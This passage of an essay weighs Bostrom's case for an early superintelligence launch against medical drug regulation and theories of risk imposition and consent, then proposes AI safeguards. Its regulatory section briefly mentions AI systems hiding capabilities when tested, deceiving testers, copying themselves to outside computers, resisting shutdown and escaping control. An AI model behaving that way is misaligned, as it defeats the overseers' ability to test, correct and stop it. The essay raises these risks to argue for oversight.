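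Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to help her choose. He can likewise study how different launch dates would affect people without saying who should pick the date. He doubts that the real decision will come from an ideal or fully legitimate process.

He responded to the point about wanting happy children by saying that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in the analysis he had postponed.

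It is reasonable to weigh the risks and benefits of superintelligence before anyone chooses, as doctors do with surgery. But this calculation can only show that an operation might be in the patient's interest, and a surgeon also needs the patient's consent. Much of the analogy's appeal comes from imagining a sick person bravely accepting a risk, and nothing in Bostrom's models corresponds to that acceptance.

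Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects mainly that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says this silence suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. His earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), describes a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first, which Häggström says AI companies have not done. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

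A patient usually has a bypass once, but companies release new AI systems repeatedly. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development wipes out humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. At 2% each, 35 releases would be more likely than not to kill everyone. Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch, but he thinks his reasoning should also apply to a gradual process. It can apply only if the risk in his models is the combined risk of all the releases.

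### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A reader applied this to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the 40 years people could expect otherwise. In a world of eight billion, under the simple model, it would be better to kill about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live another 1,400 years than not to launch. The reader thought almost everyone would find this horrible.

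The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse. If 3% of people survive, they can have children and rebuild, but if the gamble fails, nobody is left. Anyone who cares at all about the future should therefore prefer the certain death of 97% of people to a 97% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model only to show when a launch increases life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as caution about large gambles. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. It would also make the lives of the survivors and the dead extremely unequal, which some people think is bad in itself.

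The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if the starting risk is 50% and research reduces it by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic waiting model is when the risk is 32%. A sure loss of 32% of humanity would get the same score in that model.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress could excuse a government that decides not to ban AI research. It is a weaker excuse for a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone, because the company would be acting, and the people who died would not otherwise have died that day. His point about inequality is sound, but it is no reason to think the gamble is acceptable, since people can object both to a lottery that most of them lose and to a risk that they all die together.

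### Leaving out the unborn

Bostrom counts only people now alive, so in his models human extinction is no worse than the early deaths of eight billion people. One critic in the online discussion pointed out that every earlier generation could have used the same reasoning, since its members were also going to die. If each generation had risked extinction for a small chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

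Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his full position. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated and more plausible view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He also noted that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. His critic agreed that most people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring whether future generations exist.

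Even a little concern for later generations changes the result. Another reader reran the basic waiting model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 18.6%, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

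A dying person would lose much more than a tenth of what they had hoped to gain. Someone with six months left would have almost no chance of living through an 11-year wait, so they would lose nearly all of it. A society might still ask this of them, but the average doesn't show how unevenly the loss is spread.

### Has anyone asked the dying?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which they expect would kill everyone. Their *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* answers the claim that delaying superintelligence would let people die. They argue that if it kills everyone, it also kills the sick people it was meant to save. They think those people have better chances with ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools built for medicine, and brain preservation, which would store the brains of the dead in the hope that later doctors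 can revive them.

In Bostrom's models, the best pause is longer if other medicine improves. In the scenario with a 50% risk when the system is ready, it grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary death rates fall at that point to the level he expects after a successful launch. But he thinks longevity research has been slow so far, and that brain preservation, although it may already work, has attracted very few people.

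If an early launch and preservation would lead to the same long life, someone about to die should prefer preservation only if her chance of being revived is greater than the chance that the launch succeeds. If she puts her chance of revival at 10%, she should refuse a launch with a 95% risk of death but accept one with a 50% risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think the launch would almost certainly fail, so for them even a poor chance of revival is better. Their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence is, much as the FDA and a patient may disagree about whether a drug works.

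Yudkowsky and Soares also write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families either. Häggström expects that most people would find the question absurd, and that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess.

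Patients' answers about their own treatment suggest that Bostrom's formula is a poor guide to what people would accept. Most of the people with multiple system atrophy described earlier would accept far less risk for a cure than a calculation from life expectancy could justify. Bostrom expects such differences, because people may have different beliefs about the danger, care about their grandchildren, misjudge their own interests, or say what sounds respectable. Some of these are reasons to correct an answer, but a patient who refuses the gamble on superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake has not made a mistake. The people with multiple system atrophy did not have to consider a risk to their grandchildren, because the researchers asked them only about their own deaths.

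## What changes when nobody can refuse the risk

If a doctor could offer people with multiple system atrophy a cure that killed one patient in five, each patient could decide whether to take it. A superintelligence that might kill everyone would expose all of them to that risk at once, including those who would have refused it.

| Case | Who decides | Who bears the risk | Who can refuse | Can the harm be stopped or reversed? | Evidence required first |
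|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate use | Patient, doctor, company, review board, FDA | The patient, and later patients if trials slow down | The patient | The FDA can end access, but some injuries are permanent | Enough to show that the risk is reasonable for the disease |
| Federal right to try | Patient, doctor, company | The patient | The patient | An FDA hold on testing also ends access | A completed phase 1 trial |
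| Montana's clinics | Customer, health care provider, company, clinic, review board | The customer, and later patients if trials slow down | The customer | Clinics can stop, but the state may not block access | A completed phase 1 trial |
| Accelerated approval | The FDA, then each patient and doctor | Patients who take the drug, and people who pay for it | Patients can refuse the drug, but payers can't refuse the bill | The FDA can withdraw the drug, sometimes years later | An effect on a surrogate endpoint |
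| Natalizumab since 2006 | The FDA, then each patient and doctor | The patient | The patient | The company can suspend sales, but PML often kills or disables | Two years of trial data and a search for more cases of PML |
| Pig organs | Patient, surgeons, review board, FDA | The patient, close contacts and possibly everyone | The patient, and close contacts in part | Doctors may contain an infection if it spreads slowly | Animal experiments and virus tests on the pigs |
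| Launch of superintelligence | The developer, unless a government steps in | Everyone | Nobody | Not if it kills everyone | No agreed standard |

In every medical case, patients can refuse the treatment, or their parents can refuse for them. Other people have less control over its effects. A pensioner who turned down aducanumab still paid a higher insurance premium, and a stranger on another continent has no say over a transplanted pig kidney that might carry a new virus. Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk that they, like the stranger, could not refuse.

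The medical cases also leave time to react. Biogen Idec suspended sales of natalizumab after two brain infections, when nearly everyone who had taken the drug was still alive. Nobody could withdraw an AI system if its first failure killed everyone.

### One gamble, offered in two ways

Suppose 100 people face a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of 20 extra years of life. One of them is dying and can expect to live another six months, while the other 99 can expect 40 more years each. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so one in 100 is a generous estimate of how many are this close to death.

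If the gamble is a drug, taking it gives the dying woman an even chance of living 20.5 years, which raises her life expectancy by 9.75 years to 10.25. The other 99 people are healthy, and the drug would lower their life expectancy from 40 years to 30, so they decline it and lose nothing.

If the gamble is launching superintelligence, it either kills all 100 people or gives each of them 20 more years. On average, the dying woman still gains 9.75 years, but each of the others now loses ten.

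| Change in expected years of life | The dying woman | Each of the other 99 | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a drug | +9.75 | 0 | +0.1 |
| As a launch | +9.75 | −10 | −9.8 |

The acceptable-risk threshold for the whole group depends on its average baseline life expectancy. If all 100 people expected to live 40 more years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. With one dying person among them, the average falls to 39.6 years and the threshold rises to 34.0%. The dying woman's own threshold is 97.6%, but as one person in 100 she barely changes the group's.

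Many people would give her interests extra weight because she is so badly off. If each year she gains or loses counts ten times as much as anyone else's, the group's threshold rises only to 35.5%. Her years would have to count about 100 times as much to justify the 50% gamble. If everyone's years counted equally, slightly more than half of the population would have to be dying to justify it.

Drug law avoids most of this weighing because it lets people choose separately. The FDA does weigh some patients' interests against others' when it protects a trial or sets a standard of proof for a whole disease. But it doesn't have to decide how many years of life a healthy man should give up for a dying woman, since she can take the drug without exposing him to its risks.

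Letting people choose separately also protects them from gambles that benefit the group on average but leave them worse off. At a risk of 33.5%, the launch slightly raises the group's average life expectancy because the dying woman gains 13 years, even though each of the other 99 people loses about five weeks.

At a risk of 20%, all 100 people gain life expectancy, the dying woman 15.9 years and each of the others eight. But a cautious person may still object. Suppose one of the healthy people values her life in proportion to the square root of its length. The highest risk she would accept is 18%, so she would refuse a drug with a 20% risk, but she could not refuse the launch.

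The average is also a less reliable guide to a launch than to a drug. If a million dying people took the drug, about half would die and half would gain 20 years, so together they would gain close to the 9.75 million years that the calculation predicts. Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the usual argument for choosing the option with the best average outcome is that good and bad luck cancel out over many separate cases. He adds that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large for anything else to cancel them out. The same is true of a launch that could kill everyone. It would either succeed or fail, so the actual result would not be close to the average.

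### Mill's bridge

The classic argument for letting people run their own risks comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He thought society may force or forbid an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason.

Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, since nobody else can judge whether he has a good enough reason to cross. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious or excited to think clearly.

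In *On Liberty*, Mill accepts that the law may require a warning label on poison, but he objects to demanding a doctor's certificate from every buyer. He would probably have found the FDA's control over dying patients excessive. Montana's law is closer to his view, though he might have asked for clearer warnings.

Mill's principle protects choices that affect only the person who makes them, or that affect others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Mill says this liberty does not cover choices that carry a definite risk of damage to someone else. The man on the bridge can therefore risk his own life, but the taxi driver in Häggström's example, who wants to jump a drawbridge with passengers in the car, does not have the same freedom. Even if dying patients should have more freedom than American law gives them, being willing to die does not give anyone a right to launch a system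 that might kill other people.

This does not prove that society should forbid the launch. Mill points out that people often harm others legitimately, for example by winning a job somebody else wanted. When an action endangers others, society may decide whether to stop it by weighing the harms and benefits to everyone.

A vote would be one way to decide, but as with pig organs, it would still impose the risk on everyone who voted no. Even if every adult agreed to take the risk, they would be deciding for children as well.

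### Fair exchanges of risk

People could not live together if each of them had a right to veto every risk that others impose on them. Each time someone drives through a town, for example, she slightly raises the chance that a resident will die in an accident. If every resident could forbid this, nobody could drive.

Hansson therefore starts from a moral right not to be put at risk by others' actions. Other considerations can override this right, but whoever wants to impose a risk must justify it. He rejects the usual test in risk analysis, which is only whether the total benefits exceed the total risks. That test would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live far away.

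He also rejects the opposite rule, under which each risk must benefit the person who bears it. A pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive through her street, but she gains from a system that lets her drive too, or lets lorries bring food to her shop. People can also exchange different risks. A woman may live near a factory whose products she never buys and use goods from another factory that pollutes someone else's town.

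Such exchanges can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class gets most of the benefits. He concludes that people may impose a risk on someone only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The 50% gamble fails this test because 99 people would each lose ten years on average. A launch with a 20% risk might pass if everyone received the extra 20 years. But suppose some people could never afford the cures. Healthy people who could afford them would gain eight years on average. Healthy people who couldn't would run the same risk entirely for other people's benefit, and would lose eight years on average.

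A developer who accepted Hansson's rule would therefore have to show how likely the system was to kill everyone and who would get the cures, not just how much the world would gain on average.

### What could anyone say to the other 99?

Under contractualism, a family of moral theories, a principle must be justifiable to each person it affects. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies this idea to risk. His approach is usually called ex ante contractualism because it bases people's claims on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, an article that criticises this view, describes it as requiring us to satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on how much a policy raises or lowers that person's expected well-being.

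If we measure the strength of a claim in expected years, the 50% gamble narrowly fails, because the dying woman would gain 9.75 years while each of the other 99 people would lose ten. Her claim is weaker than any one of theirs, even without adding their losses together.

If the risk falls to 45%, however, her claim becomes the strongest, because she gains 10.8 years while each of the others loses seven. On this version of the theory, the launch would be permissible at any risk below 49.7%, compared with 33.6% if everyone's years are added together. Refusing to add up losses across people thus helps the dying a great deal, and an advocate of the AI gamble could use this argument.

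The result is hard to believe, because it would be the same if eight billion people each lost seven years. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the theory has other consequences that contractualists would find hard to accept. It recommends judging claims ex post, by how people actually fare.

On an ex post view, a healthy person killed by the launch has lost 40 years, while the dying woman has missed at most 20 if there is no launch. The healthy person's complaint is stronger, and unless we discount it for being unlikely, it would rule out the launch however small the risk. But the same reasoning could rule out a vaccine that spares a million people a painful illness and kills one of them. Philosophers are still looking for a version of the ex post view that avoids both results.

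These theories differ on how much risk the dying woman may ask others to bear, but under all of them the others' losses also count, and her own acceptance of the risk does not cancel those losses. She can take a drug without justifying the risk to people it doesn't affect, but if she asks for a launch, she has to give the other 99 a reason to face the risk with her.

### A ban also decides for the dying

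Bostrom reverses a slogan about AI risk, saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This raises a difficulty for critics who rely on consent. A ban on superintelligence would bind even a dying woman who would gladly take the gamble, and she could not opt out of it, just as her neighbours could not opt out of a launch. If a policy were wrong whenever somebody could not opt out of it, both the ban and the launch would be wrong.

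Consent therefore cannot decide the matter alone, but the two policies still affect people differently. Under a ban, the dying woman keeps her six months but loses a chance of living longer. If a launch fails, her neighbours lose decades they could otherwise have expected to live.

Mill thought that failing to help can be wrong and that society could sometimes compel people to save a life. But he called for much more caution about punishing inaction than about punishing harmful acts. The deaths of some 170,000 people a day are surely a grave enough reason to demand sacrifices, but it does not follow that the dying may demand sacrifices without limit.

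Suppose a man will die without a new kidney and his neighbour is the only match. A living donor's risk of dying in the operation is well below one in 1,000, but doctors still may not take the kidney if the neighbour refuses. The comparison is imperfect, because removing a kidney also violates the neighbour's body and leaves him with only one. But it suggests that needing rescue gives someone only a limited claim to put others in danger.

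Another case, Hansson's example of a gas leak in a chemical factory, is more favourable to the dying. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still choose to release the gas, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

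Someone could argue that the dying are in the repairman's place, and that the rest of us should accept some risk to save them. This argument is persuasive when the risk is small. Suppose a launch gave the dying woman 20 extra years if it succeeded but brought the other 99 no benefit. If everyone's years count equally, the launch would still be worthwhile at any risk below about 0.5%. The interests of the dying can justify a small risk to everyone, but the 99 face a risk of one in two, far larger than the one in 1,000 that the factory's neighbours face.

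Because a government can lift a ban if researchers later find a safer method but can't undo a failed launch, it has a strong reason to wait. That will not console a woman who dies in the meantime. A society that asks her to wait should do more to help her in ways that don't endanger others, such as paying for medical research and making it easier for her to get investigational drugs.

### If everyone is mortal, is everyone a patient?

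Bostrom could also object that the other 99 will die eventually too, and that superintelligence might give them far more than 20 years. If success brings each person 1,400 years, as in his simplest model, the 50% gamble adds an average of 699.5 years to the dying woman's life and 660 to each of the others' lives. Everyone gains expected years, so the conflict in the example disappears.

This reply depends on the size of the benefit, which is much more speculative than the fact that people die, and on how people value very long lives. Someone who cares only about the next 60 years has a threshold of 33% whether success brings 60 years or 1,400. She may have a limited imagination, as Bostrom suspects, but that doesn't entitle her neighbours to risk her life.

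Even if everyone is a patient because everyone is mortal, patients can refuse treatment. Mortality is therefore a good reason to offer everyone a choice about the risk, but launching a potentially catastrophic AI system cannot give everyone that choice.

An advocate could say that reasonable people would consent if they understood the odds, and some contract theories rely on this kind of hypothetical consent. Hansson objects that nobody has shown that all reasonable people would use the same rule for deciding under uncertainty. A cautious woman who turns down a 20% risk and a neighbour who accepts it may agree about every probability, and neither has made a mistake.

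The 99 can also wait several years for safety research, much as a healthy customer in Montana can wait for a drug's later trials.

### Ordinary life already imposes risks

Nobody asks a child's permission before driving past her school. If we accept this, it may seem inconsistent to demand more from AI developers.

A strict right not to be put at risk by others would forbid nearly all ordinary activities, a difficulty philosophers call the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions. The right could apply only above a certain threshold of risk, or people could be allowed to impose risks as long as they compensated those whose rights they infringed. The article finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right is untenable unless someone can justify a particular threshold.

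The reply refutes the claim that all risks require unanimous consent. It doesn't show that a launch is acceptable, because a launch differs from ordinary risks in several ways. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 6,700. A launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone would expose each person to as much risk of death as 67 years of traffic. Most people also benefit from roads every week, and a town with too many accidents can lower its speed limit.

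Compensation matters too. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that people often treat it as part of what makes everyday risks permissible. A driver who injures a pedestrian must pay for her care, and if he kills her, he or his insurer may have to pay her family. If a developer's AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair. Applied strictly to each victim, this principle might forbid even driving, since nobody can repair a death. It is more convincing when applied to a society. After a terrible crash, the survivors can look after the injured, punish the driver and rebuild the road, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to repair anything.

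### What AI regulators could borrow

The usual exceptions for dying patients don't fit an all-or-nothing launch, but the ordinary rules that protect people from untested drugs are more useful.

A drug company must produce evidence before it sells a drug, and regulators don't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Häggström wants the same burden of proof for AI developers, who would have to show convincingly, before releasing a system, that the risk of catastrophe is small.

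Stronger evidence is appropriate when more is at stake. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He might say that he knows it is unloaded, but if someone wanted to point it at his head and pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse. By the same reasoning, tests good enough for a chatbot that recommends recipes may be inadequate for a system that could kill everyone.

Sufficient evidence is much harder to define for AI than for drugs. Drug companies first test a drug on a few dozen people, so if it kills some of them, everyone else is safe. AI developers can't test the risk of human extinction on a small group first. They would need about 300 launches without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the risk per launch is below 1%.

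They must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of whether a system can break into computers or will deceive its users. Like surrogate endpoints in drug trials, these results can mislead. A confirmatory trial can reveal the mistake with a drug, but the only equivalent trial for superintelligence would be launching it.

In August 2025, Häggström raised two further problems with companies' safety tests: a finite set of tests cannot cover every situation an AI system will meet, and a capable system might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Drugs can also fail after approval, but they can't detect a trial and act differently during it.

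During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Colleagues who calculated the risk thought this very unlikely, though Häggström notes that their report still recommended further work. The test went ahead in July 1945, and the public had no say in it. The atmosphere did not ignite, and the physicists could at least base their calculations on well-tested laws of physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts how a superintelligence would behave.

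Independent review is easier to transfer to AI. FDA staff can read confidential results that patients never see, and members of a review board have no financial stake in the treatment. Reviewers of AI systems would need the same access to a developer's results and the same independence. Developers should not be able to switch to a more lenient review body, as Montana's clinics can with their review boards. Because the public bears the risk, reviewers should also answer to the public and publish their reasons when they allow a launch.

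Regulators could also copy the stopping rules used in drug trials. Researchers often decide before a trial begins what results would make them end it, so that nobody has to decide under pressure with money at stake. An AI developer could commit in advance to stopping if a system deceives its testers or tries to copy itself to outside computers. The rule has to take effect well before a disaster, because the first disaster could kill everyone.

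Somebody also needs the power to enforce the rule. When the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, the company at first refused. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake might do the same. Unlike a drug, a sufficiently capable AI system might also resist being switched off.

Developers can still learn from gradual releases. Like a drug company moving from phase 1 to phase 3 trials, they can give a new system to a few users, restrict what it can do, and expand access if nothing goes wrong. This should catch harms that appear early and stay local, such as dangerous medical advice. It offers less protection against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

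### When the risk stays with the patient

For some uses of AI, the drug precedent applies directly. Suppose an AI system designs a new cancer drug, and a dying woman wants to take it before the trials are finished. If the drug harms her, her neighbours are unaffected, and anyone who distrusts a drug designed by AI can refuse it. This corresponds to the version of the 100-person example in which she gains 9.75 years and the others lose nothing.

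The FDA can treat such a drug like any other investigational drug. The drug's origin matters only if it affects the risks or what doctors know about them. For example, an AI system might propose a compound so unlike existing drugs that doctors have little idea which side effects to look for, so the first patients would need closer monitoring.

The same reasoning could cover a treatment that an AI system designs for a single patient with a rare mutation, or an operation in which it guides the surgeon's instruments. In each case, the patient can learn what is known about the risk and decide for herself. If her prospects without treatment are poor, regulators have the same reason to be flexible as they would if no AI were involved.

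This holds only if the treatment's risks fall only on the patient. An engineered virus that could spread to other people would raise the same problems as a pig organ, however willing she was to take it.

Her consent also covers only the treatment, not the development of the AI system that designed it. This hardly matters if the company used a specialised program that could do little except model proteins. But if it built a system that might escape human control, it put everyone else at risk before she was offered the drug, and she cannot consent to that risk for them.
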